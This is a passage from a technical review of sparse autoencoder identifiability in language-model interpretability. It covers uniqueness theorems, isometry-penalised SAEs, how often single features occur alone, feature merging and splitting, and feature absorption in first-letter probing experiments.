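### Making SAEs more identifiable

Nelson and colleagues try three changes to the SAE that the theorem suggests. First, they replace TopK with AbsTopK, which keeps the k pre-activations with the largest absolute values and allows negative strengths. This removes the need for pairs of opposite latents, which raise the coherence to almost 1. Second, they add a penalty for poor isometry. For each input, the penalty measures how far the directions of the 2k latents with the largest pre-activations are from perpendicular. They call an SAE with these two changes an "identifiable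 SAE", or iSAE. The third change gives iSAE-ME, in which the encoder repeats its computation five times, using each estimate of the code to compute the next.

The isometry penalty is the average of (λ − 1)² over the eigenvalues λ of the matrix of dot products between the 2k selected directions. For unit vectors, this equals (2k − 1) times the average squared cosine between pairs of them, so perpendicular directions have a penalty of 0. Random directions in 768 dimensions would have a penalty of about 0.103 at k = 40.

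Nelson and colleagues trained several SAEs of each type, with 4,096 latents and k = 40. Their synthetic data came from 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions, and their real data from layer 12 of Pythia-160M. The overlap in the table is the number of latents active in both runs divided by the number active in at least one.

| Data | SAE | Squared error | Isometry score | Cosine between dictionaries | Overlap of active latents |
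|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | TopK | 0.447 | 0.098 | 0.606 | 0.113 |
| Synthetic | AbsTopK | 0.318 | 0.106 | 0.935 | 0.487 |
| Synthetic | iSAE | 0.318 | 0.101 | 0.933 | 0.487 |
| Synthetic | iSAE-ME | 0.001 | 0.102 | 0.999 | 0.997 |
| Pythia | TopK | 0.166 | 0.183 | 0.813 | 0.398 |
| Pythia | AbsTopK | 0.177 | 0.183 | 0.873 | 0.631 |
| Pythia | iSAE | 0.179 | 0.114 | 0.858 | 0.526 |
| Pythia | iSAE-ME | 0.148 | 0.132 | 0.797 | 0.375 |

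On the synthetic data, the better encoder accounted for nearly all of the difference between AbsTopK and iSAE-ME. The isometry penalty changed almost nothing, because the learned directions were already about as close to perpendicular as random ones. With 40 active features, iSAE-ME found nearly the same codes in every run, although the coherence bound guarantees uniqueness for only 3 active features. The poor result for TopK is partly an artefact of the synthetic data, in which strengths took both signs, so a TopK SAE would have needed two latents for each direction.

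The results on Pythia were different. The penalty brought the isometry score close to that of random directions, but the overlap between runs fell from 0.631 to 0.526. iSAE-ME had the smallest error and a better isometry score than AbsTopK, yet it had the lowest overlap between runs. Nelson and colleagues attribute this to the optimisation. Isometry did seem to help when they replaced the encoders with the greedy sparse-coding algorithm, since the overlap was then higher for iSAE (0.472) than for AbsTopK (0.398). On DINOv2, an image model, the penalty also raised the encoders' own overlap from 0.524 to 0.585.

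More stable SAEs were no better at detecting known concepts. In a test that used latents from Pythia to detect pre-specified concepts, all four SAE types had an accuracy between 0.906 and 0.909.

### Sparse codes inside a trained classifier

All of these theorems assume that activation vectors are sparse sums of feature directions. Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, derive this for a classifier. In their setting, each input is a possibly complicated but invertible function of a vector z of n features. The label probabilities depend on z only through n′ weighted sums, A\*z, where the matrix A\* has n′ rows. When n′ is smaller than n, the labels themselves depend on a compressed version of the features.

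Their Theorem 4.4 applies to a network that predicts these probabilities perfectly and whose activation vector has at least n′ entries. The part of the vector that affects the predictions must be a linear function Az of the features, and A and A\* must send exactly the same vectors to zero. If A sent some z to zero that A\* did not, the network would make the same prediction for that z as for no active features, which would be wrong. The vectors that a matrix sends to zero determine which of its columns can cancel, so A has the same spark as A\*. If the spark of A\* exceeds 2k and at most k features are active, the network's activation vector determines all n strengths.

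This explains how a trained network could learn to store more features than it has dimensions in a form that sparse coding can read. But it gives unique codes for a *known* A, and an SAE has to learn A from the activation vectors. Zhou and Klindt's own experiment shows how much this matters. They trained linear encoders with 8 outputs on data with 16 features, of which 1, 2 or 3 were active at a time. When they used the true feature strengths to guide the decoding, sparse inference recovered those strengths almost perfectly in all three cases. Ordinary linear regression explained only about half of the variance in the strengths, as expected with 8 dimensions for 16 features.

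Unsupervised dictionary learning, which is closer to what an SAE does, reached an average correlation of about 0.86 with one active feature and did notably worse with two or three. With one active feature, every vector lies along one of 16 distinct rays, so the data determine the dictionary. The imperfect correlation in that case must therefore come from the learning method or too little data.

The result also requires a wide enough network. Zhou and Klindt prove that if the activation vector has fewer than n′ entries, the best encoder is generally nonlinear, and the activation vector is then no longer a linear function of the features. Language models choose among tens of thousands of possible next tokens using vectors with hundreds or thousands of entries, so it is quite unclear whether they meet this condition. Zhou and Klindt say the largest gap in their theory is whether a true set of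 sparse features exists, and they doubt that data or theory could ever settle this.

### Do real activations meet the conditions?

The uniqueness theorems hold for data that meet their assumptions. They apply to language models only if the descriptions are sparse enough, the data rich enough and the residual small enough, and the evidence so far is not encouraging on any of the three.

Exact sparsity is hard to test. The TopK SAEs on Pythia use 40 latents per input and leave about 17% of the squared length unexplained. The unexplained part might be noise, structure that no sum of directions captures, or further features that would need more active latents. In Peng and colleagues' theorem, K is the largest number of features active on *any* input, so a few unusually dense texts raise K for the whole dataset. On those texts, the sparsest code may be wrong in the same way as with the five rays.

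Their richness condition cannot hold in a finite dataset if K is 2 or more, because each input supplies only one point in the space of strengths, and a finite number of lines can cover all the points. One can treat this as an idealisation, but the theorem also requires every set of K features to occur, and there are too many sets. Peng and colleagues' largest SAE has 131,072 latents, 128 of them active at a time, and they trained it on 90 million texts. Even if no three latents fired together more than once, these texts could show at most 8% of all possible sets of three.

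Nelson and colleagues' richness condition is much easier to satisfy, since it requires only two suitable inputs per latent. Their diversity condition is harder, because each set of 40 latents that fires together must do so with widely varying strengths. Few such sets are likely to recur often, even in the 512 million tokens Nelson and colleagues used for training.

The limit on the residual is the clearest failure. It is

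ε ≤ ζ(1 − δ)α / (8√k(α + 2)), where α = √(1 − (2δ/(1 + δ))²)

Here ζ measures how varied the strengths are, and it cannot exceed the length of the longest code. Even with δ = 0 and the largest possible ζ, the limit at k = 40 is less than 1% of the length of the longest activation vector. Nelson and colleagues scaled their inputs to length one, so a squared error of 0.166 on Pythia corresponds to a residual of about 41%, some 60 times the limit. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to these SAEs, so their instability doesn't contradict it.

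The condition is also far stricter than necessary. On synthetic data, the iSAE-ME's runs agreed almost perfectly even though its typical residual, about 3%, was still above the limit. Recovery may therefore still succeed when the condition is violated, though it is no longer guaranteed.

### Features that always occur together

There is one violation that no improvement in the SAE can repair. Suppose two features with perpendicular directions a₁ and a₂ are active on exactly the same inputs, with strengths that vary between 1 and 2. The identity from the parent and child example, with λ = −½, gives

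z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ = (z₁ − ½z₂)a₁ + z₂(a₂ + ½a₁)

Except in the extreme case z₁ = 1, z₂ = 2, both strengths on the right are still positive, so the two descriptions are equally sparse.

Suppose one network represents features with directions a₁ and a₂, and another represents features with directions a₁ and a₂ + ½a₁. With the strengths above, the two networks produce identical activation vectors on every text. Any method that uses only these vectors must give the same answer for both networks, so it must be wrong about at least one. An extra assumption, such as that the strengths vary independently, might give a reason to prefer one answer, but that answer would be only as reliable as the assumption.

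If the two strengths are always equal, even the number of features can't be recovered. The vector is then z(a₁ + a₂), and one latent in the direction a₁ + a₂ reproduces it with half as many active units. Every sparsity penalty is lower for this merged latent. Nelson and colleagues' richness condition excludes such pairs, because two inputs that share one of the features always share the other. It also excludes the earlier example of dogs and pets, because any two inputs about dogs also share the "pet" feature.

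Inputs that contain one feature without the other can lead an SAE to learn the two features separately, but only if those inputs affect the training loss enough. Suppose both features have strength 1 and occur together on 99.8% of their inputs, while each occurs alone on 0.1%. The directions a₁ and a₂ then give the sparsest exact description that two latents allow. An SAE with one latent for the pair and one for feature 1 reconstructs every input exactly except those with feature 2 alone, where it still reconstructs half of the squared length. Its average squared error is 0.0005, on vectors whose squared length is nearly always 2. It needs only one active latent per input, while the true description nearly always needs two, so even a very small sparsity penalty gives the wrong dictionary a lower training loss.

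## Inputs in which a single feature is active

When feature i is the only one active, the activation vector is zᵢaᵢ, which points exactly along the feature's direction. When several features are active, the vector is the sum of their contributions, and an SAE has to compare many such sums to work out the parts. Data that consist mostly of inputs with a single active feature are therefore the most favourable case for recovery, and several of the positive results for SAEs assume something close to it.

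Inputs with a single active feature help identify that feature only if the SAE uses one latent for each of them. If a single latent reconstructs zᵢaᵢ exactly, its decoder direction must be aᵢ, because no multiple of another direction equals zᵢaᵢ. If two or more latents together reconstruct it, none of them has to point along aᵢ.

### Recovery when joint events vanish

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, analyse a simplified SAE. The encoder's rows equal the decoder's directions, the gate is a ReLU, and there are no biases and no sparsity penalty. The M features are independent, and each is inactive with probability S. Their Theorem 2 has three premises:

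- The SAE has at least M latents.
- No two feature directions have a positive dot product.
- S tends to 1.

In the limit as S approaches 1, an SAE with the true feature directions and any spare latents set to zero minimises the loss. Inputs with several active features become negligible in this limit compared with inputs with only one. When only feature i is active, with strength z, latent i has a pre-activation of z. Every other latent j has a pre-activation of z⟨aⱼ, aᵢ⟩, which is zero or negative, so the gate turns it off. The decoder therefore returns zaᵢ, and the error is zero.

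Cui and colleagues word the theorem as if the SAE then recovered the strengths on every input. The proof supports this only for inputs with a single active feature, and their examples of joint events, discussed below, contradict the wider claim.

Dorrell points out that at most 2d directions in d dimensions can satisfy the premise about dot products, so 768 dimensions allow at most 1,536 features. A random direction has a positive dot product with about half of all others. With 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions, an input with one active feature would turn on about 2,000 wrong latents, and the squared error would be roughly ten times the squared length of the input.

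A threshold solves this problem when only one feature is active. If the coherence is μ, a JumpReLU gate with threshold θ turns on only the correct latent whenever the feature's strength lies between θ and θ/μ. For μ = 0.19, which is typical of these random directions, the strength can vary about fivefold. A TopK gate with k = 1 picks the correct latent at any strength.

### Zero loss with the wrong directions

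Cui and colleagues also claim, in their Theorem 3, that the solution is unique up to the order of the latents if the SAE has exactly M of them. Their proof looks for dictionaries with zero loss on all singletons, but it works through only the case of two perpendicular features. The argument breaks down with three. Let the features have directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and let the SAE have the latents

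w₁ = (1, 1, −1)/√2, w₂ = (−1, 1, 1)/√2, w₃ = (1, −1, 1)/√2

If feature 1 is active alone at strength 1, the pre-activations are 0.71, −0.71 and 0.71. Latents 1 and 3 fire, and the decoder returns 0.71(w₁ + w₃) = (1, 0, 0), which equals the input. The other two features are also reconstructed exactly, so the loss is zero on every input with a single active feature, although no latent has a cosine above 0.58 with any feature.

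Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, study this freedom more generally. Their framework allows separate encoders and decoders, and also covers relatives of SAEs such as transcoders, which predict a network component's output from its input. They replace the loss by an approximation that counts only features active in isolation:

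Σᵢ mᵢ‖aᵢ − D g(Waᵢ)‖²

The weight mᵢ is the probability that feature i is active alone, times its average squared strength when it is active. Suppose each of the M features is active with probability 1 − S, so an average of c = M(1 − S) features are active. For c ≤ 1, Tang and colleagues prove that the approximation differs from the true loss by at most c²C, where C is the largest squared error on any input. At c = 0.1, the difference is at most 1% of C. At c = 1, the bound is useless because the loss can never exceed C.

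Tang and colleagues' Theorem 3.3 puts the true directions into the encoder and decoder and bounds the approximate loss by M²ν²Σᵢmᵢ, where ν is the largest dot product between two different directions. An SAE that always returned zero would have an approximate loss of Σᵢmᵢ, so the bound is informative only if ν is below 1/M. For the 4,096 random directions, the bound is about 600,000 times the loss of the SAE that returns zero. Successful recovery gives near-zero loss only when the interference is tiny or the gate removes it, but Tang and colleagues omit this condition when they describe what the theorem shows.

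Their Theorem 3.4 shows that the approximate loss is zero if and only if D g(Waᵢ) = aᵢ for every feature. Many wrong dictionaries satisfy this condition, so zero loss does not show that a dictionary is correct. In one of their experiments with four features, an SAE reached almost zero loss although none of its directions matched a true one. The encoder mixed the features and the decoder undid the mixing. Tang and colleagues attribute the existence of such solutions to spare latents, but none of the three latents in the example above is spare.

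A sparsity penalty removes these particular solutions. With unit-length decoder directions, the three mixed latents code each singleton with two active latents and a total strength of 1.73, while the true dictionary uses one latent at strength 1. An L1 penalty, an L0 penalty or a TopK gate with k = 1 therefore favours the true dictionary. Apart from the gate, nothing in either of the two theoretical losses favours sparsity.

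### What joint events do to a correct dictionary

Cui and colleagues' Theorem 1 states that if the feature directions form opposite pairs or regular polygons, the true dictionary minimises the loss at every level of sparsity, not only in the limit. This is true for opposite pairs, because the SAE then reconstructs every input exactly, but it is false for the three colours at 120°. The proof shows only that the average residual is zero, which does not guarantee a zero gradient, let alone a minimum.

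If colours 1 and 2 are both active at strength 1, latents 1 and 2 each fire at 0.5, so the SAE returns half of the activation vector, with a squared error of 0.25. Lengthening all the SAE's directions slightly, so that every reconstruction grows by 5%, reduces the error on this joint event to 0.226 and raises the error on a singleton of strength 1 from 0 to 0.0025. If the change is small enough, the reduction in error on joint events outweighs the increase on singletons, however rare the joint events are.

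Cui and colleagues use the theorem to argue that SAEs generally fail to recover features. Their two examples do not depend on the theorem, because they show what an SAE with correct directions and a simple encoder does on a joint event.

| Example | Feature directions | True strengths | Latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrinking | (1, 0), (0, 1), (0, −1) | (0.5, 1.0, 0.8) | (0.5, 0.2, 0) |
| Vanishing | Three colours at 120° | (0.7, 0.5, 0.3) | (0.3, 0, 0) |

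In the shrinking example, the strongest feature drops from 1.0 to 0.2, and a weaker one now looks strongest. The SAE still reconstructs the activation vector, (0.5, 0.2), exactly. *Diagnosing and Fixing Latent Recovery in Sparse Autoencoders* warns about this situation, in which the dictionary is correct and the reconstruction is exact but the strengths are wrong. A better encoder would not help, because strengths of (0.5, 0.2, 0) produce the same vector.

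In the vanishing example, colours 2 and 3 disappear for different reasons. Because the colour directions sum to zero, a perfect sparse coder would return (0.4, 0.2, 0), which gives the same vector, so no method could detect colour 3. Colour 2 disappears only because the encoder does not correct for interference.

As a remedy, Cui and colleagues propose a reweighted SAE, which multiplies each entry of the residual by its own weight before squaring. If e is the error in the strengths, z − ẑ, the ordinary loss of the correct dictionary differs from the squared length of e by

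eᵀ(AᵀA − I)e

Weighting the entries with a diagonal matrix Γ replaces AᵀA with AᵀΓ²A. Cui and colleagues give smaller weights to entries in which many features interfere, and treat high variance in an entry as a sign of little interference. On synthetic data with 200 features in 20 dimensions, the weighted SAE estimated the strengths better than an ordinary one when sparsity was low, with similar reconstruction error. It also raised an automatic interpretability score by an average of 3.8 points across the 12 layers of Pythia-160M. The score measures how well a language model can predict when a latent fires from a written description of its top inputs.

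Making the two losses closer in value does not guarantee that the best SAE moves closer to the truth. In the shrinking example, the residual is zero, so the weighted loss is zero for any weights, and the lost strengths are not recovered. The gain on Pythia suggests that the latents became easier to describe, which is weaker evidence of feature recovery than a match with known features.

In the same synthetic data, sparsity has to be extreme for active features to occur mostly alone. With 200 independent features and S = 0.99, an input has two active features on average, and only 31% of the inputs with any active feature have exactly one. At S = 0.999, that share is 90%. Cui and colleagues found that the average number of true features that activate the same latent fell as S increased, as their theory predicts.

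### One solo appearance per feature

Separability is a weaker assumption than a majority of singletons, and goes back to a 2003 paper by David Donoho and Victoria Stodden on non-negative matrix factorisation. Data are separable if every feature is the only active one on at least one input. All other inputs may have more than one active feature.

Dorrell uses separability to ask when a dictionary with one latent per feature can be a local optimum of the reconstruction loss with an L1 penalty. He assumes an ideal encoder, one input on which no feature is active, and the following inequality for every feature k:

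Σ_{j≠k} (1 − cos θₖⱼ) · E[zⱼ] / zⱼ(solo) ≤ 1

θₖⱼ is the angle between decoder directions k and j, E[zⱼ] is the average strength of latent j over all inputs, including those where it is zero, and zⱼ(solo) is its strength when it appears alone. Under these conditions, the dictionary passes Dorrell's test for local optimality, which means that certain small changes cannot lower the loss.

The inequality greatly narrows the cases that separability seemed to cover. Suppose the directions are perpendicular and each feature's solo strength is typical of its strength whenever it is active. Each term is then the share of inputs on which feature j is active, and the sum is the average number of *other* active features, which must be at most 1. If 34 features are active on average, the inequality holds only if the solo strengths are about 34 times the typical ones. Dorrell notes that the condition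 is sufficient but not generally necessary, since additional inputs can only make his test easier to pass. However, a dictionary that passes the test is not necessarily the best one, as the next example shows.

### How many joint events make features merge

The competition between true and merged directions can be worked out exactly for one latent. Let the latent have direction u, of length one, and let an ideal encoder choose its strength s. With Dorrell's form of the L1 penalty, 2λs, the cost of an input x is

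‖x − su‖² + 2λs = ‖x‖² − 2s(u·x − λ) + s²

The best non-negative strength is s = max(0, u·x − λ), and it lowers the cost by the square of that number. The latent's average gain is therefore

G(u) = E[max(0, u·x − λ)²]

Only the part of the projection above λ counts, and squaring it gives more weight to a few long projections than to many short ones. *Feature Recovery Requires Structured Event Regimes in Sparse Reconstruction* explains merging using a similar quantity, the amount of residual that projects above the sparsity threshold.

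Two perpendicular features, a and b, have strength 1 whenever they are active. Each occurs alone with probability p, and they occur together with probability q. The merged direction is m = (a + b)/√2. With λ = 0.3, the gains on each kind of input are as follows.

| Input | Probability | Gain of a | Gain of m |
|---|---|---|---|
| a alone | p | 0.490 | 0.166 |
| b alone | p | 0 | 0.166 |
| a and b together | q | 0.490 | 1.241 |

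So G(a) = 0.49p + 0.49q and G(m) = 0.331p + 1.241q. G(m) is larger once q exceeds about 0.21p. At that point, a occurs without b on 83% of its inputs. An SAE with only one latent for these two features can therefore do better by representing a mixture, even if only one of them is active in most events.

A second latent changes the result. The pair {a, b} gains 0.98p + 0.98q. In the pair {a, m}, latent a codes its own singletons, and m codes the joint events and, less well, the singletons of b. This pair gains 0.656p + 1.241q, which is more than {a, b} gains only when q exceeds about 1.24p, or when each feature occurs with the other on more than 55% of the inputs where it is active.

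The sparsity penalty has opposite effects in the two cases.

| λ | One latent: m beats a if q exceeds | Two latents: {a, m} beats {a, b} if q exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.08p | 4.12p |
| 0.3 | 0.21p | 1.24p |
| 0.5 | 0.28p | 0.62p |

A heavier penalty favors the true direction when there is one latent, because singletons have only short projections onto m and the penalty removes most of them. With two latents it favors merging, because {a, b} has two active latents on every joint event and both are penalized.

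These thresholds compare only the named candidates, and a slightly tilted direction can do better than any of them. Turning a single latent slightly from a towards b barely shortens the projection of singletons of a, but it lengthens the projection of every joint event. At q = 0.1p, the best direction is about 6° from a. At q = 0.21p, where a and m each give a gain of 0.593p, a direction about 12° from a gives 0.625p. The best direction switches abruptly to m only at about q = 0.29p.

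Tilting the two latents in the pair {a, b} towards each other also increases the gain. At q = p, tilting each by 11° raises it from 1.96p to 2.04p. The tilt shrinks towards zero as joint events become rarer, so a high proportion of singletons protects the directions from small errors as well as from complete merging.

When q is large enough, {a, m} does better than {a, b} even with tilting. At q = 3p, {a, m} gains 4.38p, while {a, b} gains 3.92p, or 4.34p with the best equal tilts. Both features still occur alone, and Dorrell's inequality still holds if neither is present on more than half of the inputs. A dictionary with one latent per feature can therefore pass a test for local optimality even though a partly merged dictionary has a lower loss.

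### A latent that fires alone

Suppose the SAE has a third latent to spare. It can then keep both true directions and add m for the joint events. On an input with both features at strength 1, the two ways of coding it compare like this:

| Code | Active latents | Squared error | Penalty | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a and b, each at 0.70 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.84 | 1.02 |
| m at 1.11 | 1 | 0.09 | 0.67 | 0.76 |

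The merged latent has a smaller error and a smaller penalty, so adding it lowers the loss for any q above zero, though a latent for some other feature might lower it more. A latent for an unrelated perpendicular feature of strength 1 that occurs on a share f of the inputs lowers the loss by 0.49f, while the merged latent lowers it by 0.26q. The spare latent therefore represents the joint event when every feature without a latent occurs less than about half as often as a and b occur together.

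With the latents a, b and m, exactly one latent fires on every input that contains either feature. Researchers who looked only at the latents would see three features that never occur together. Each of these inputs is a learned singleton, but those that activate m are joint events, so a learned singleton is no evidence of a true one. The directions of a and b are now exactly correct because the joint events no longer affect them, but both latents miss every joint event, so each has a recall of 50% at q = p.

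The interpretability researcher Chris Olah gives an example in which every input pairs one of five colours with one of three shapes, such as a green circle. The example has eight basic features and no singletons. *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* used synthetic data inspired by this example, and its SAEs learned composed features. In Olah's example, an SAE could have 15 latents, one for each pair, so that every input activates only one latent and looks like a singleton. If the eight feature directions are perpendicular and all strengths are 1, these latents give a loss of 0.76 per input at λ = 0.3, compared with 1.02 for the eight basic ones.

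If the strengths never vary in this example, the 15 sums do not determine the basic directions, because adding any vector to all five colour directions and subtracting it from all three shape directions leaves the sums unchanged. An input with only "green" active would reveal the direction of green.

A merged latent is easier to detect when feature strengths vary. In the example with a, b and m, the merged latent fires alone only if the two strengths differ by at most (2 − √2)λ, or about 0.18 at λ = 0.3. With a larger difference, the latent for the stronger feature fires as well. A researcher could check whether the inputs on which a latent fires alone all lie along one ray, as inputs with only one active feature must. The check would need precise data, because with strengths of 1 and 0.82 the activation vector is only about 5.5° from m. Even a perfect ray would not prove that the latent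 represents a single feature, because two features whose strengths always have the same ratio when they occur together also produce a single ray, just as two of the five rays in a plane can add up to a third.

### How rare true singletons can be

If many independent features are each rarely active, the number active on an input approximately follows a Poisson distribution. If an average of c features are active per input, the probability that exactly one is active is about ce⁻ᶜ.

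| Average number of active features | Singletons among inputs with any active feature |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 95% |
| 1 | 58% |
| 5 | 3.4% |
| 10 | 0.05% |
| 34 | 6 × 10⁻¹² % |

With an average of 34 active features, the probability of a singleton is about 6 × 10⁻¹⁴. At that rate, the 8 billion activation vectors that Bricken and colleagues used for training would contain 0.0005 singletons on average, whereas separability requires at least one for each feature. With an average of 40 active features, the probability falls to about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶.

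Features of real text are not independent, and some tokens may activate far fewer features than others, so inputs with only one active feature could be more common than this. We cannot determine how common they are by counting active latents, because a TopK SAE with k = 40 normally activates 40 latents whatever the input contains, and an SAE with an L1 penalty may activate one latent for two features.

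An SAE does not need singletons (inputs in which a single feature is active) to recover feature directions. Choi and colleagues trained a ReLU SAE on synthetic data in which so many features were active at once that a singleton would almost never occur, and it still learned almost perfect decoder directions.

A possible reason follows from the gain formula. If u lies in the plane of a and b, features perpendicular to that plane do not affect u·x. We can then take p as the probability of a without b, or equally of b without a, whatever else is active. For two independent features that each occur on a fraction π of inputs, the ratio q/p is π/(1 − π). It reaches the one-latent threshold of 0.21 at π = 17% and the two-latent threshold of 1.24 at π = 55%. If 34 of 16,384 equally common features are active on average, each occurs on only 0.2% of inputs, and q is about 0.002p.

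## Features that depend on other features

Independent rare features seldom occur together, so a sparse autoencoder has little tendency to merge their directions. But many features of real text depend on one another. For example, a sentence in French is not in German, and the token "short" always starts with S. This changes which dictionary has the lowest loss. When one feature never occurs without another, as "short" never occurs without "starts with S", the true directions aren't even a local minimum of the loss.

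### What the other latents do while one is off

Dorrell derives a condition that every optimal dictionary must satisfy when the loss has an L1 penalty, the encoder is ideal, and the decoder directions have length one. The case of two latents shows where this condition comes from.

Suppose two latents have strengths z₁ and z₂, and the angle between their directions is θ. The SAE can subtract a small amount εz₂ from z₁ and compensate by adding ε times the first direction to the second. The reconstruction stays the same, and after the second direction is rescaled to length one, the total strength is lower by ε(1 − cos θ)z₂. This change would always reduce the total strength if z₁ could become negative.

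Since it can't, the SAE has to raise z₁ wherever the subtraction would take it below zero. Let *high* be the largest strength that latent 2 reaches while latent 1 is off. Raising z₁ by ε × *high* on every input, with a matching change in the constant offset, keeps it non-negative but makes the penalty larger. The exchange then pays only if (1 − cos θ)E[z₂] exceeds *high*, where E[z₂] is the average strength of latent 2 over all inputs. The reverse exchange pays if (1 − cos θ)E[z₂] is below *low*, the smallest strength of latent 2 while latent 1 is off. An optimal pair must therefore satisfy

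low ≤ (1 − cos θ) E[z₂] ≤ high

and the same with the latents swapped.

With more latents, the condition covers all of them at once. Take the codes of all inputs on which latent d is off. From each entry, subtract that latent's average strength over all inputs, then divide by the same average. The negated cosines between direction d and the other directions must lie in the convex hull of these normalised codes, which means that some weighted average of the codes equals them:

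−cos θ_dj = Σᵢ yᵢ (zⱼ⁽ⁱ⁾ / E[zⱼ] − 1) for every latent j

The weights yᵢ are non-negative, add up to 1 and cover only inputs on which latent d is off. If all directions are perpendicular, the left side is zero, and some reweighting of these inputs must give every other latent its usual average strength.

The table applies the pairwise version to four kinds of dependence. Relative strength means z₂/E[z₂].

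| Relation between the features | Relative strength of latent 2 while latent 1 is off | Cosines that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, each at strength 1 on 5% of inputs | 0 or 20 | All |
| Mutually exclusive, each at strength 1 on 5% of inputs | 0 or 20 | All |
| Never both off | For example, 0.5 to 3 | Up to 0.5 |
| Nested, with latent 1 as the parent | 0 | Only 1 |

Independent features pass because switching one off does not change the range of the other. Range matters more than correlation, so two features that nearly always occur together can also pass, as long as each sometimes occurs strongly without the other.

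Mutually exclusive features, such as "mammal" and "fish", behave like independent ones in pairs, but a large set of them has to pass jointly. If category j occurs with probability qⱼ and some inputs belong to no category, Dorrell shows that one latent per category passes exactly when

Σ_{j≠k} qⱼ(1 − cos θₖⱼ) ≤ 1 for every category k

Perpendicular directions always meet this condition, but strongly opposed ones may not unless about half of the inputs belong to no category. However, if every input belongs to some category, as when every word has a part of speech, perpendicular directions fail because the SAE can lower the penalty by moving a little of one direction into the constant offset.

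An SAE fails to recover two features that are never both off if their directions are too similar, because it can merge part of one into the other without needing a negative strength. Dorrell trained two-latent dictionaries on toy data of this kind, varying the angle between the features' directions, and found substantial mixing only where the condition predicted it.

Nested features, where a child never occurs without its parent, are the extreme case. The child's strength is always zero while the parent's latent is off, so only identical directions would pass the test. Therefore, no optimal latent is active only when another latent is active.

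### Why the child takes over the parent's direction

By the pairwise argument, an SAE with the true directions of a parent p and a child c can lower its loss by making a small change. To calculate the effect of the full change, let p and c be perpendicular, with strength 1 whenever they are active, and replace the child's direction c with (p + c)/√2. The SAE needs no extra latent, because c never occurs alone. An input with p alone has the same loss as before. With a penalty of 2λ times the sum of the strengths, the losses for an input with both p and c are as follows.

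| Dictionary | Strengths of active latents | Squared error | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p and c | 1 − λ and 1 − λ | 2λ² | 4λ(1 − λ) | 4λ − 2λ² |
| p and (p + c)/√2 | √2 − λ | λ² | 2λ(√2 − λ) | 2√2λ − λ² |

The difference is

λ(4 − 2√2 − λ)

which is positive for every λ between 0 and 1. At λ = 0.1, the cost of a joint event falls from 0.38 to 0.27. The saving does not depend on how often the parent occurs alone, so more examples of pets that aren't dogs would not protect the "dog" direction. The loss also falls steadily as the child's direction turns from c to (p + c)/√2. Gradient descent that started from the true dictionary would move away from it.

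This is absorption, and it produces the gap in the parent's firing pattern described earlier. L0 penalties and TopK gates also reward absorption, because one active latent replaces two. They don't reward a partial transfer, though, because the count falls only when the parent's latent turns off completely.

A few inputs where the child feature c occurs without its parent p do little to prevent absorption. One such input, with c at or above its average strength, is enough for the pair to pass Dorrell's pairwise test. But at λ = 0.3, the absorbed pair has a lower loss than the true pair until c occurs without p on about 45% of the inputs where c occurs. Passing the test is therefore only weak evidence of an optimum, as it is for merged latents.

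The same condition explains why broad latents split. Suppose a network represents "dog" as well as several breeds. A "dog" latent alongside a latent for each breed would be a parent with nested children, which is unstable. If the dictionary instead has one latent per breed, each containing the "dog" direction, the categories are mutually exclusive and therefore stable. Dorrell treats absorption as a special case of splitting in which one of the categories is "dog, but none of the listed breeds".

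### First letters in language models

Chanin and colleagues coined the term feature absorption in 2024, after studying a task with a known right answer for every token. They gave Gemma-2-2B prompts of the form "tartan has the first letter: T", with a few solved examples before the token of interest, and recorded the activation vector at that token. For each of the 26 letters, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the activation vector whether the token starts with that letter. They trained the probes on 80% of the tokens and tested them on the rest. For each probe, they then looked for the SAE latent with the most similar encoder direction. The SAEs came from Gemma Scope, a public collection, and had about 16,000 or 65,000 latents.

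Each letter had one clearly matching latent, or at most a few, but no SAE classified first letters as well as the probes did. First-letter latents tended to have high precision and low recall in SAEs with a low L0, and low precision and high recall in SAEs with a high L0. Average F1 was highest at an L0 of roughly 25 to 50 in the first half of the network and 50 to 100 in the second half. The best L0 also varied from letter to letter, so Chanin and colleagues warn against treating any of these values as optimal.

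Low recall alone could just mean that the encoder is poor. To find out what replaced the missing latent, Chanin and colleagues set latents to zero one at a time and measured how much the correct letter's score fell relative to the average score of the other 25. This showed that the latent for "short" had taken over the "starts with S" direction. The result matches the derivation well, because "short" never occurs without "starts with S". They report absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones and their own SAEs for Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B.

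Absorption differs from a milder kind of splitting. In one layer-0 SAE, one latent detected lowercase "l" and another detected uppercase "L". A probe that used both latents was much better at detecting the letter than a probe that used only one. Such splitting does little harm to interpretation, because a researcher can easily find both latents. An absorbed feature is harder to find because its missing cases are scattered across latents that appear to represent something else.

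### When a shared latent replaces the specific ones

A sparse autoencoder can also do the opposite and learn one latent for "fruit" but none for apples, bananas or pears. *HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) also calls this absorption, but distinguishes it from the gaps that Chanin and colleagues found. The paper's model has no separate parent feature. Each child direction is v + αrᵢ, where v is a direction all the children share, the rᵢ are perpendicular to v and to each other, and α sets how much the children differ. If k children are active, the activation vector is kv plus α times the sum of their rᵢ.

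With a penalty of λ per active latent, one latent for each active child reconstructs the vector exactly and costs λk. A single latent in the direction v costs λ and leaves a squared error of α²k. The shared latent is therefore cheaper when

λ > α²k/(k − 1)

For k = 1 it is never cheaper. For large k the threshold approaches α².

This comparison leaves out codes that use fewer child latents than there are active children. With α² = 0.25 and two active children, the threshold is λ = 0.5, where both codes cost 1.00. But an ideal encoder with only child latents could represent "apple and banana" by the apple latent alone, at strength 1.8. The squared error is then 0.45, compared with 0.50 for the shared latent, and the total cost is 0.95. Since both of these codes use one latent, the shared latent is not the best choice at any λ when two children are active. With three active children, the threshold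 rises only slightly, from 0.375 to about 0.39.

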